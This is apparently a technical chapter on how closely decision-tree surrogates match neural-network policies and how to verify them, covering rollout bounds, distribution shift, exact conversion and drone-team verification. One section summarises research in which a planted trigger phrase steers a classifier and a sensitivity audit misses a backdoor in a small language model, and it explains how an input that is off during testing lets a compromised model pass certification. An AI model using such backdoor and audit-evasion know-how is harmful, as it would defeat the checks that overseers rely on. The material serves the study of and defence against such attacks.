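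## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

Even if the environment, the starting states and both policies are the same as in testing, the rate of disagreement on single states does not directly give the rate at which whole rollouts will differ, because one different action can change every state after it.

### From single decisions to whole rollouts

Start the surrogate and the network in the same state and give both runs the same random numbers, so that chance events such as gusts of wind turn out alike. Assume that each policy always chooses the same action in the same state. As long as the policies agree, the two runs pass through identical states, and they can part only at a step where the policies disagree. Let $e_h$ be the probability that the surrogate, at step $h$ of its rollout, is in a state where the network would act differently, and let $e$ be the average of these rates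 over all $H$ steps. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

$$\Pr[\text{the runs ever part}] \;\le\; e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_H \;=\; He.$$

If an event that depends only on the rollout, such as a collision, occurs in the network's run, then either it also occurs in the surrogate's run or the two runs have diverged. Such an event with probability $p$ under the surrogate therefore has probability at most $p + He$ under the network. Extending a safety proof from a tree to the network requires this step.

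The rate $e$ must come from the steps of real rollouts, in the same environment and from the same starting states that the conclusion will cover. The bound does not hold for a rate measured on a grid of states, a sample balanced by action or VIPER's weighted training set. Either policy can control the rollouts, since the runs are the same until the policies first disagree. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the chance of a rollout containing at least one disagreement is the same under either policy. The per-step rates can still differ, as they did in ViZDoom, because they also count disagreements after the first, when the runs may no longer match.

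With published figures, the bound is often uninformative. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, a study of simulated drones, the trees disagreed with the networks on 2.1% of held-out pairs. A rollout lasts 200 steps, so $He = 0.021 \times 200 = 4.2$, which is no help as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The trees' collision risk was 0.3% and the safety threshold was 1%. To show that the networks also stay below 1%, $He$ would have to be below 0.007 and $e$ below 0.000035. That is about one disagreement in 28,600 decisions, or 1/600 of the measured rate. The calculation also treats the team as a single policy, but each drone has its own tree, and the runs diverge as soon as any drone acts differently. With five drones and equal disagreement rates, each tree would need a rate below 0.000007.

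The bound cannot be tightened if $e$ and $H$ are the only information. Suppose the surrogate never crashes, and the network agrees with it except at the first step in a share $He$ of the starting states, where the network's action causes a crash. The rate of disagreement averaged over $H$ steps is then $e$, and the network crashes with probability exactly $He$.

A tester who keeps whole rollouts can tighten the bound by replacing $He$ with $r$, the share of rollouts that contain any disagreement, which lies between $e$ and $He$. The drones' 97.9% rate of matching actions is compatible with very different values of $r$. It could be as low as 2.1% if all the disagreements fell in a few bad rollouts, and it would be $1 - 0.979^{200}$, or about 98.6%, if they occurred independently at each step.

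### When the states change

Next, let the distribution of states change from $D$ to $D'$, and suppose that no state becomes more than $k$ times as probable as before. Summing over the states where the policies disagree gives

$$1 - F_{D'} \;=\; \sum_{s:\,\hat\pi(s)\neq\pi(s)} D'(s) \;\le\; k \sum_{s:\,\hat\pi(s)\neq\pi(s)} D(s) \;=\; k\,(1 - F_D).$$

If no state becomes more than $k$ times as common under the new distribution, the fidelity gap grows at most $k$-fold. With a gap of 0.021 and $k = 10$, it can reach 0.21, so the guaranteed agreement drops from 97.9% to 79%. At $k = 48$ or more, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The worst case occurs when the new distribution puts its extra weight exactly on the states where the policies disagree. The bound also implies that if the gap grows sevenfold, as it did in ViZDoom, some states became at least seven times as common.

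If the new distribution includes states that had zero probability under the old one, no finite $k$ exists. When a share $m$ of the new states lies outside the old range and the rest are at most $k$ times as probable as before, the gap is at most $k(1 - F_D) + m$. Suppose someone widens mountain car's starting range from 0.2 to 0.4 around the same centre. Half of the starting states then lie in the old range, where each is half as probable as before, and half lie outside it. If the policies disagreed on 2.1% of starting states in the old range, they could disagree on up to $0.5 \times 0.021 + 0.5$, or about 51%, of those in the wider range, with nearly all of that figure coming from the untested half.

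If only the starting states shift, and none becomes more than $k$ times as probable, the chance that the surrogate's run ever diverges from the policy's grows by at most a factor of $k$, because the environment's transition probabilities stay the same. A change in those transition probabilities can compound at every step. If it makes each step's outcome up to 1.1 times as probable, a particular 200-step rollout can become $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million, times as probable.

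The problem is worse in an environment without randomness. In mountain car, a slightly weaker engine moves almost every later state to a new point, so again there is no finite $k$. The new points may be very close to the old ones, but the bound does not depend on distance. Using their closeness would require assuming a limit on how fast each policy's action can change between neighbouring states, which a tree violates because its action jumps at every threshold.

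### Lost reward and the surrogate's own states

Imitation learning, in which one policy learns from another's actions, has results that look much stronger, most of which bound the imitator's loss of reward. If a rollout can earn at most $R$, and the surrogate's run diverges from the network's with probability at most $He$, the surrogate earns on average at most $RHe$ less than the network. Foster and colleagues cite a three-state problem that attains this rate. When every step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $H$, so the loss can grow with the square of the horizon.

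DAgger and VIPER collect states from the surrogate's own rollouts, and an exact identity explains why that helps. Let the surrogate control the first $h$ steps and the network the rest, then raise $h$ by one step at a time. Each increase changes the expected reward by the loss from one surrogate action, taken in a state that the surrogate reached and followed by the network's control. Adding up these losses gives the entire difference in expected total reward $J$:

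$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \hat\pi}\big[V(s_h) - Q(s_h, \hat\pi(s_h))\big].$$

Here $V$ and $Q$ are the network's values, as in VIPER's weights. If no single wrong action lowers the network's expected return by more than $u$, the loss is at most $uHe$, with $e$ measured on the surrogate's states. Suppose a wrong push in mountain car would delay the network by at most five steps, so $u = 5$. With $e = 0.021$ and $H = 200$, the surrogate would then need at most 21 more steps on average. The cruder bound, $RHe$, gives 840 more steps, which is uninformative because the task stops after 200.

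Bastani and colleagues used the identity to derive a guarantee for a general version of their method, but it does not cover VIPER itself. The guarantee requires a learning procedure whose average loss over the passes approaches that of the best fixed policy. They point out that no decision-tree learning procedure is guaranteed to do this, so VIPER uses CART as a heuristic instead.

A small $u$ protects the surrogate's reward but not its fidelity to the expert. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule and the second action can repair any mistake in the first. DAgger soon earns the expert's full reward by learning only the second action. The resulting surrogate could replace the expert without losing reward, but it would not explain the expert's first action.

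### When the horizon drops out

The main result of Foster and colleagues is that the horizon factor can disappear when the learner fits whole rollouts. A candidate policy that would part from the network in a share $r$ of rollouts gets through $n$ recorded rollouts without a mismatch with probability $(1-r)^n$, however long each rollout is. Their learner minimizes the logarithmic loss, which is large when a candidate gives low probability to the recorded actions. If the candidates form a finite set $\Pi$ that includes the network, and the network is deterministic, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

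$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The guarantee depends on the horizon only through $R$, or through the size of $\Pi$ if the policies use a separate rule for each step. In experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards rescaled to a fixed total, the lost reward stayed level or fell slightly as rollouts grew longer. In a bracket-closing task, the lost reward rose with length because longer strings required a more complex expert.

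A readable surrogate violates the central condition because a small tree usually cannot reproduce the network, whereas the imitators in those experiments had the same architecture as their experts. If even the best candidate tree disagrees with the network on a share $\varepsilon$ of the network's states, the guarantee for ordinary behaviour cloning becomes proportional to $RH(\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n + \varepsilon)$, which Foster and colleagues state is tight in general. More data shrink the first term in the bracket but not $\varepsilon$, which depends on the trees and is multiplied by the horizon $H$.

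Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, analyse students that cannot represent their teacher. Their measure, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes a student for actions to which the teacher assigns low probability, over the student's own rollouts. They prove that a common way of scoring candidate students, used by DAgger and its relatives, can select the wrong one because it scores them on states that earlier policies visited. In a two-step example, a bad student often enters a state where a good student would imitate the teacher poorly. The good student almost never enters that state, but it appears often in the recorded data, so the procedure can start with the bad student and never switch to the good one. The remedy is to give less weight to any history that the candidate would produce less often than the policy that recorded it.

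VIPER also pools states from earlier passes, so a tree's agreement with the network on the pool can differ from its agreement on its own rollouts. Only fresh rollouts from the finished tree or the network provide the $e$ or $r$ in the transfer bound.

The divergence itself suits ordinary trees badly. It becomes infinite as soon as a student takes an action to which the teacher gives no probability, which happens at every disagreement with a deterministic network. But Liu and colleagues also prove a result for the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that always stays finite. For a deterministic network, Foster and colleagues showed that the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' rollouts is within a constant factor of $r$, the chance that the runs ever part. The two results together imply that some procedure can find a surrogate with

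$$r(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c\,\Big(\min_{\pi' \in \Pi} r(\pi') + \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}\Big),$$

where $c$ does not depend on the horizon. With enough data, then, the surrogate is nearly as faithful as the best tree of its size, up to the factor $c$. How faithful the best tree is remains an empirical matter, and for a small tree and a long rollout even its $r$ may be close to 1. The procedure also keeps a separate weight for every candidate, which is impractical for the enormous number of possible trees.

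### Continuous actions

All these bounds count exact matches, so they fail for continuous actions such as forces and steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a learner who sees $n$ exact values of a function that changes at a limited rate. The learner can predict new values to within about $1/n$, yet in the worst case can expect none of the predictions to be exactly right. The disagreement rate is then 1, however close the predictions are. A useful bound has to account for the size of each discrepancy and how the system responds to it.

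In a stable system the response fades. Suppose that, with the network in control, an extra push of size $\delta$ shifts the state $t$ steps later by at most $C\rho^t\delta$, where $\rho$ is below 1. The surrogate's run is the same as the network's run with an extra push at each step, equal to the difference between their outputs. If that difference never exceeds $\delta$ on the surrogate's rollouts, the states of the two runs are never further apart than

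$$C\delta\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots) \;=\; \frac{C\delta}{1-\rho}.$$

With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this is ten times $\delta$, however long the rollout. The stability condition applies to the system under the network's control, so the surrogate may be a tree with abrupt jumps. If the tester can measure the discrepancy only on the network's rollouts, the system must instead be stable under the surrogate's control, and a tree's jumps make that hard to achieve.

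Simchowitz and colleagues show that demonstrations alone are not always enough to achieve that second kind of stability. They construct tasks in which the system is stable both without control and under the expert, yet the imitator's error when it controls the system for $H$ steps is at least on the order of $1.05^H$ times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. For 200 steps, the factor is about 17,000. The theorem applies when the learner has only recordings of the expert, does not know the system's equations, and produces a smooth policy that responds only to the current state, with any added noise independent of that state.

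The proof uses two systems that yield identical demonstrations but respond differently in a direction the demonstrations do not explore. Near the resting point, a single number $a$ describes the imitator's response in that direction. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies a small error by $1.5 + a$ in one system and by $a - 0.875$ in the other. These multipliers always differ by 2.375, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. Whatever $a$ the learner picks, the error grows by at least 18.75% per step in at least one of the systems. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained an ordinary imitator on a system of this kind, its performance in operation worsened during training while its validation loss fell.

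The theorem applies to linear formulas and soft trees because they are smooth. It doesn't apply to hard trees, which are not smooth, but a companion theorem covers every kind of imitator, including those with jumps or memory. If the system may be unstable without control, the error can grow like $2^H$, again up to a ceiling. The construction needs many state variables, at least 48 for a horizon of 200.

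These theorems apply to someone who has only a log of past decisions. An engineer distilling a network usually has a simulator and can query the network in new states, and the answers would show which of the two systems is the real one. More varied recordings also help. If the expert stabilizes the system and its states spread smoothly in every direction, as they can when someone adds noise to its actions, the bound on a smooth imitator's error grows only in proportion to the horizon, but this result does not extend to hard trees.

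### Two models that no sample can tell apart

Simchowitz and colleagues exploit a direction absent from the data. The same idea also limits testing in general. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that a sound model and a compromised one can pass every check that depends only on a model's inputs, its outputs and the correct answers on a certification sample, with identical results, and still behave differently in use. These checks include accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage (how often a model's set of candidate answers contains the correct one).

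The proof constructs the pair. Let $s(x)$ be the score from which a model $f$ derives its prediction, and let $v$ be an input that equals zero in every case the certification distribution can produce. Define a second model $f'$ with the score

$$s'(x) = s(x) + W\,v(x).$$

$v$ is zero in every certification case, so the two scores are equal and no test based on such cases can separate the models better than chance. But only $f'$ depends on $v$. If $v$ becomes 1 in deployment, the score of $f'$ moves by $W$, and a large enough $W$ reverses its predictions. In a numerical check with $W = 8$, both models scored 82.4% on the certification data. Once $v$ became active, $f$ kept its accuracy, while that of $f'$ fell to 40.9%.

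This is the shift bound's case without overlap, and ordinary distillation can produce it without an attacker. Suppose mountain car had a third input, an ice warning that is always zero in the simulator. Training adjusts each weight in the network's first layer in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the warning's weights stay at their random initial values unless the training method also shrinks unused weights. CART cannot split on a column that never varies, so the tree does not use the warning. Even if the tree matched the network in every simulated state, the network would still react arbitrarily to the first real warning.

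This can also happen when an input varies slightly. Shakhovska and colleagues state a second theorem for an input whose variance on the certification data is at most $\varepsilon^2$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the difference between the two models' results does too, but their sensitivities remain far apart. In their check, coverage differed by less than 0.005 for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1. The weight $W$ has to stay fixed as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because a large enough weight would make even a small variation detectable. When an on/off input is rarely on, the data may never show it on. If the ice warning appears in one state in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 independent states has an 82% chance of containing no warning.

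Their proposed answer is a "competence envelope", the set of operating conditions under which the model's predictions are reliable enough and its pattern of sensitivities stays close enough to a reference pattern. They tested it on a classifier that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. Coverage fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 in May as the news changed, and the sensitivity pattern drifted when training data were scarce, so the two requirements failed under different conditions. The envelope resembles a domain of use with a measured boundary. But they needed labelled messages from the later months to find where coverage fails, so the boundary for a new kind of change can be found only after someone has data from it.

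The sensitivity requirement was also weaker than the theorem suggests. In one experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare phrase in the training messages so that anyone could later use it to steer the classifier. At the strongest setting, the phrase misled the model in 88% of cases, but the drift in sensitivity reached 0.18, below the envelope's limit of 0.20, so the compromised model would have passed. With a small language model, the audit missed the planted phrase completely, because the researchers computed the sensitivities on text that didn't contain it.

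Shakhovska and colleagues contrast a model's behaviour with its internal structure, and conclude that nobody can certify a closed model against failures like this one before deployment without access to its internals. That conclusion follows only if the tester must accept the cases the certification distribution supplies. A tester who may choose the inputs can set $v$ to 1, query both models and see the difference of $W$ in their outputs. Inspecting a model's internals without activating the input, as in the language-model audit, can reveal less than one well-chosen query.

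Foster and colleagues prove a similar advantage for imitation. They add to a task one state that the expert never enters but that reveals which of two possible experts the learner is imitating. Learning from recordings leaves an error of order $H/n$, and so does DAgger, because nothing in the algorithm directs the learner to that state. A learner that deliberately visits the state identifies the expert within a few episodes.

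The tester still has to find an input on which the two policies differ. If 20 on/off inputs are always zero in the simulator, switching on each one alone takes 20 queries per state. If the network reacts only to a particular combination, there are about a million combinations to try, and each may matter only at some positions of the car. Failing to find a difference rules one out only if the queries cover every case, or if the tester knows enough about both policies to bound how much they can differ on untested inputs.

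## Proofs that cover every state in a region

A tester who has the network's weights can use software to compare the network with a decision tree over infinitely many states at once, because both are formulas that give an action for every state. If the software proves that they choose the same action throughout a region, the fidelity gap is zero under every distribution confined to that region. The tester does not need to know which states are common, and the result still holds if the environment changes, as long as the new states stay inside the region.

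We can prove how closely a surrogate matches a network either by rewriting the network as an exactly equivalent tree or rule list, or by proving a limit on the error of an approximate surrogate. It is easier to prove a property of the surrogate alone and attribute it to the network, but this leaves open how well the two agree.

### Rewriting a network as a tree

The most common type of artificial neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off in any state. The network's output is a linear function of the state among states with the same pattern of on and off neurons.

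Take a made-up network for mountain car that has two hidden neurons and chooses only between pushing left and pushing right:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 100v), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ -x - 0.9), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 + h_2 - 0.1.$$

It pushes right if the score is positive and left otherwise. Two neurons allow four patterns:

| Neurons that are on | States | Score | Pushes right when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $v \le 0$, $x \ge -0.9$ | $-0.1$ | Never |
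| $h_1$ | $v > 0$, $x \ge -0.9$ | $100v - 0.1$ | $v > 0.001$ |
| $h_2$ | $v \le 0$, $x < -0.9$ | $-x - 1$ | $x < -1$ |
| Both | $v > 0$, $x < -0.9$ | $100v - x - 1$ | $100v - x > 1$ |

The table is already a decision tree. It tests whether $v > 0$, then whether $x < -0.9$, and then applies the condition in the last column. The tree has seven leaves and chooses the network's action in every state, including states that no rollout reaches. (The match is exact in ideal arithmetic. A computer rounds its numbers, so the running network could differ in states extremely close to a boundary.)

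A much simpler tree with three leaves is almost as good. It pushes right if $x < -1$ or $v > 0.001$, and left otherwise. It disagrees with the network only in a small triangle between positions −1 and −0.9, which covers 0.02% of the rectangle of states. The disagreement arises because the condition $100v - x > 1$ has a slanted boundary, which an ordinary tree can follow only in steps. Ten steps would shrink the area of disagreement to a tenth but require more leaves, and no finite number of steps would remove it. The triangle can still matter despite its small area, since a car that turns round on that part of the slope has a velocity near zero and may pass through it.

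### How large the exact tree becomes

*Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) uses the same construction to break a network policy into sub-policies. If the tree tests every neuron on every path, a single hidden layer of $d$ neurons produces $2^{d+1} - 1$ nodes, which is 7 for two neurons and about 8.6 billion for 32.

Most of those branches are empty, because no state produces their combination of on and off neurons. With two state variables, each neuron switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. With four variables the maximum is 41,449 pieces, and with 14 it is about 1.3 billion. The number of state variables can therefore determine whether an exact tree is feasible for a modestly sized network.

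*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that never creates the empty branches. Before adding a test for a neuron, the algorithm solves small linear programs to check that some state on the current branch turns the neuron on and another turns it off. Once every neuron is fixed on or off along a branch, it compares the linear scores of the actions and adds tests until one action scores highest for every state in the leaf. Each test uses a weighted sum of all the variables, as in a soft tree, but every state follows a single path.

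The proven upper bound on the number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the hidden layers if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers stay fixed. But the exponent is large. Doubling the width of two hidden layers multiplies the bound by 16 for mountain car, which has two variables, and by 256 for cart-pole, which has four.

The algorithm converted each of Chang and colleagues' mountain car and cart-pole networks into an equivalent tree in less than a minute. They then used a solver to check whether the car reaches the flag within a set number of steps from every starting position between −0.11 and −0.10, an interval well outside the usual starting range. When they encoded all the steps as one formula, checking even a network with a single hidden neuron took more than 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) for horizons beyond 38 steps. Checking its equivalent tree, which has three leaves,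 took that long only beyond 64 steps. They could not check any cart-pole controller beyond ten steps.

A second method advances one or two steps at a time and encloses the reachable states in a rectangle before it continues. It handled 200 steps of mountain car and 25 of cart-pole. It ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network in mountain car, and up to twice as fast in cart-pole. The rectangles also contain states the system cannot reach, so the method can fail to prove a true property. Anything it proves about the tree also holds for the network, because the two are the same function.

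Chang and colleagues use the trees for verification and keep the network in operation. A person who wants to read the policy needs a smaller tree. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) compares an exact conversion with a method that learns part of the tree from data. The exact conversion preserved the network's decisions better, but the learned trees were the most compact.

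### What a shortened list leaves out

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) shows that shortening an exact surrogate can make it match the network less closely. The paper converts small classification networks into lists of rules. The networks have two hidden layers, of six and three neurons, and all their inputs are categories, such as a person's occupation or the price band of a car. The full list agrees with the network on every possible input. The shortened list keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training example. Lal and Mithal also fitted an ordinary decision tree to the network's labels and measured how well both surrogates matched the network on the test cases that the network got wrong.

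| Dataset | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Short list's agreement, all test cases | Short list's agreement, network's errors | Fitted tree's agreement, network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 38.5% |

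On Adult Income, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, removing 96% of the rules reduced agreement by less than one percentage point. On Nursery, removing only 38 of 280 rules left a list that matched the network in barely half of the cases where the network was wrong. Those cases make up just 1.2% of the test set, so they have little effect on the overall figure. Lal and Mithal conclude that users can safely prune the lists to make them easier to understand. That is reasonable for someone who wants a summary of typical behaviour, but the deleted rules are the ones for inputs unlike any training example. Pruning therefore removes the exact list's guarantee on those inputs, where a fitted surrogate has no guarantee either.

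*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) makes a similar reduction before the tree is built. It describes complete conversion as intractable in practice and builds only the branches whose neuron patterns occur in the data. The resulting tree matches the network throughout every region that contains a data point, including at unrecorded states, which is not guaranteed for a fitted tree. The converted tree has no branches for the other regions.

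The NN2Rules datasets can also be checked with a simpler proof. Adult Income, for example, has 108,864 possible input combinations, so a computer could query the network and any surrogate on all of them. Exhaustive testing gives the same certificate as a theorem when the domain of use is finite and small enough.

### Fitting until a solver finds no violation

If the surrogate has to stay small, it will differ from its target somewhere, and the useful statement is how much. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, obtained such statements for physical systems. Their target is the system's equation of motion, $\dot{x} = f(x)$, which gives the rate of change of the state $x$, and their surrogate $g$ is a small ReLU network. They want a number $\varepsilon$ such that

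$$\|f(x) - g(x)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in a region } \mathcal{X}.$$

The procedure alternates between fitting and checking:

1. Sample states from the region and fit $g$ to the values of $f$ there.
2. Choose $\varepsilon$, either as a target set in advance or as a number somewhat above the largest error in the sample.
3. Ask a solver for a state in the region where the error exceeds $\varepsilon$.
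4. If the solver returns one, add it and some nearby states to the sample and go back to the fitting step. If the solver proves that no such state exists, stop.

The solver works on the formulas for $f$ and $g$, so its answer covers the whole region. The sample affects only how quickly the loop finishes. Vidal and Ferry describe a similar loop for pruning a tree ensemble. Each counterexample becomes a new constraint until the pruned and original ensembles agree everywhere.

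A proved $\varepsilon$ also removes the problem of compounding errors. Abate and colleagues replace the system by $\dot{x} = g(x) + d$, where the disturbance $d$ can vary over time but never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. Setting $d = f(x) - g(x)$ recovers the real system, and the solver has proved that this difference stays within $\varepsilon$ throughout the region. Every trajectory of the real system within the region is therefore also a trajectory of the disturbed surrogate. If no allowed disturbance can drive the surrogate into a dangerous state, the real system is safe too. The real system may also be safe when some disturbances do cause failures, because those disturbances may never occur in reality.

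Abate and colleagues applied this to six models. Their surrogates had between 10 and 28 hidden neurons, and fitting, checking and safety verification together took between 19 and 308 seconds. Flow\*, an established verification tool, was faster on two of the models but gave no usable result on the other four. They analysed each surrogate by splitting it into its linear regions, as in the mountain car example. A surrogate with 28 neurons has about 268 million possible activation patterns, but only 12 occurred. The error check took the most time, and Abate and colleagues name it and the number of linear regions that the safety tool can handle as the two main obstacles to larger systems.

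### From equations of motion to policies

When the target is a network policy, $f$ is the network itself. The solver no longer has to handle terms such as sines and exponentials, but it has to reason about every neuron in the network, which is usually far larger than the surrogates in those experiments. The tree adds little difficulty, because each of its leaves is a box with a fixed action. For a leaf with box $B$ and action $a$, the solver looks for a state $s$ in $B$ where the network gives a higher score to some other action $b$:

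$$s \in B, \qquad z_b(s) > z_a(s).$$

If it proves that none exists for any $b$, the tree and the network agree throughout the leaf, apart from ties. A tree with 100 leaves and three actions requires 200 such searches, which can run in parallel.

With discrete actions, the loop will rarely end in complete agreement, since the network's boundaries are usually slanted or bent. Each counterexample adds a step to the tree's staircase, but smaller triangles of disagreement remain. The tester can stop early and issue a certificate for the leaves that passed. In the leaves that failed, the tester can treat both actions as possible and try to prove the desired property for either one, much as the disturbance $d$ is used for continuous motion. In the mountain car example, a proof that the three-leaf tree reaches the flag, with either push allowed inside the triangle, would also hold for the network.

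Continuous actions fit the original scheme more directly, but a tree with a constant action in each leaf is a coarse approximation. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) studies surrogates that are constant on each region, which are the most similar to regression trees in this line of work. Edwards and colleagues expect them to be simpler than piecewise linear surrogates but less precise for the same number of regions. Gradient descent cannot train them because a step function is flat almost everywhere, so they are trained with a search method that scales less well but can minimize the largest error directly. CART also avoids gradients, but it minimizes average error over the data, whereas $\varepsilon$ depends on the worst state.

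The number of leaves also grows quickly with the number of variables. If the network's output varies steadily in every direction, halving the error of a piecewise constant surrogate means halving the width of each leaf's box in every direction. This takes four times as many leaves with two variables and 16,384 times as many with 14. A surrogate with linear formulas in its leaves needs fewer of them, but each leaf is harder to read.

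### Why the comparison is hard

The difficulty of proving agreement depends on what the surrogate imitates. Vidal and Ferry note that comparing two decision trees takes polynomial time, since a program can check that each pair of overlapping leaves gives the same action. Two trees with 1,800 leaves each have only about 3.2 million pairs. But deciding whether one tree is equivalent to an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

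Verifying a neural network is NP-hard, which Farooq and Iqbal give in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* as a reason to verify trees instead. Comparing a tree with a network does not avoid this difficulty. A tree with a single leaf that always pushes right matches the network only if the network never prefers another action, and checking this is a network verification problem.

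NP-hardness describes the worst case. In practice, according to Vidal and Ferry, better algorithms and hardware made leading solvers for one common class of optimization problems between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s to 2026. They also describe a compromise that requires equivalence only in plausible regions, such as those near the data. This makes the search smaller, but it leaves out the states for which a proof would be most valuable.

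In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared how long it takes to verify a decision tree and a neural network that play Pong. For each of five states, they computed how far the state can move before the policy changes its action. This took less than 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node VIPER tree. On a comparable network, Reluplex, then a leading network verifier, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth, even though it computed the distance much less precisely.

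### Proofs about VIPER trees

This speed is the main reason to verify the tree rather than the network. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never misses the ball in their simplified Pong. Because a game can go on forever, they proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. Repeating the argument covers a game of any length. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree divides the states into boxes, so a solver can treat the whole game as a set of linear cases.

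The solver found the counterexample mentioned earlier, in which the paddle oscillates and may miss a ball that starts near the edge. Bastani and colleagues found that they could repair the fault either by adding a test at the top of the tree or by making the paddle one unit longer. In both cases the solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

These proofs would help someone who wants to deploy the tree, but they provide very little information about the network. The network did not share the tree's fault, but Bastani and colleagues state that they cannot know whether it fails from other starting positions. They based the extra test on the tree's failure, without considering what the network does there, and the longer paddle changes the game itself.

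For cart-pole, the solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up from every starting state in which each variable is within 0.05 of zero. The proof covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step task, and it uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its resting point. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, although both earned a perfect reward. They then fitted a tree to a classical controller instead and proved, again using an approximation of the equations, that the system settles under this tree from every state within 0.03 of rest. Since this tree was not fitted to the original network, the proof does not apply to that network.

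### From trees to networks in a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal went further than the VIPER study by checking whether properties proved for trees also held for the networks. Their simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and cooperate to capture three stationary targets within 200 steps. Each drone observes 14 numbers, stays put or moves in one of four directions, and sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within eight cells. Most of the results are for teams of five.

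They fitted each drone's tree to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes. Trees that used only the raw observations agreed with the networks on 78.2% of held-out pairs. With up to 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours in range, agreement rose to 97.9%. Increasing the trees' maximum depth from 15 to 20 increased their size from about 1,800 internal nodes each to about 4,200, but added only 0.4 percentage points of agreement.

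A translator turned the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in a random process. Farooq and Iqbal specified 18 properties: five about safety, six about progress towards the targets and seven about cooperation. The trees satisfied 16 of them, including all five safety properties. They failed the other two because they captured all three targets only 43.8% of the time, below the required 50%, and did not divide up roles as clearly as required. Verification took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

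PRISM's results are exact for the model it receives, but that model only approximates the trees. In the model, a drone takes its leaf's action with a probability estimated from held-out data, 0.94 on average, and otherwise moves at random. This allows for some disagreement with the network, but random errors are milder than the worst-case disturbance in *Neural Abstractions*. The full team also has too many joint states to check, so the model considers collisions pair by pair, replaces the other drones with statistical averages from 1,000 further rollouts, and adds up the risks. Farooq and Iqbal explicitly do not claim provably conservative bounds.

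Their allowance for error in the pairwise estimates supports that caution. It is 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. That alone exceeds the 1% threshold for collision risk, although they write that it leaves the risk well below the threshold. For five drones, which form ten pairs, the allowance would raise the estimated risk from 0.3% to 1.1%, also above the threshold.

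To test whether the results carried over, Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes and compared six of the properties:

| Property | Trees, from PRISM | Networks, from simulation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Any drone leaves the grid | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Minimum separation kept throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
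| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

The safety figures differ by at most 0.6 points, far less than the worst case allowed by the disagreement rate and the horizon. The trees did slightly worse than the networks in all six rows, so the verified figures understated the networks' safety here, but the method does not guarantee this. Differences in points also tend to be small when events are rare. The trees' collision rate, for example, is 1.5 times the networks', but the difference is only 0.1 points.

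Farooq and Iqbal explain the pattern by where the disagreements occur. Of the states in which a tree and its network differ, 68% are crowded, with at least three neighbours within communication range, and only 7% have another drone within two cells, close enough to risk a collision. The disagreement rate in these close states depends on how common they are, which the study does not report. The tree and the network would disagree in about 0.7% of them if they made up 20% of all states, but in almost 15% if they made up 1%.

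The evidence about the networks in this study comes from the simulated episodes, which provide a direct estimate of the networks' collision rate that does not depend on the trees. The trees add a readable account of how collisions happen, because an engineer can trace the paths to collision-prone leaves and extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes. That account applies to the networks only to the extent that the trees and networks agree in those states.

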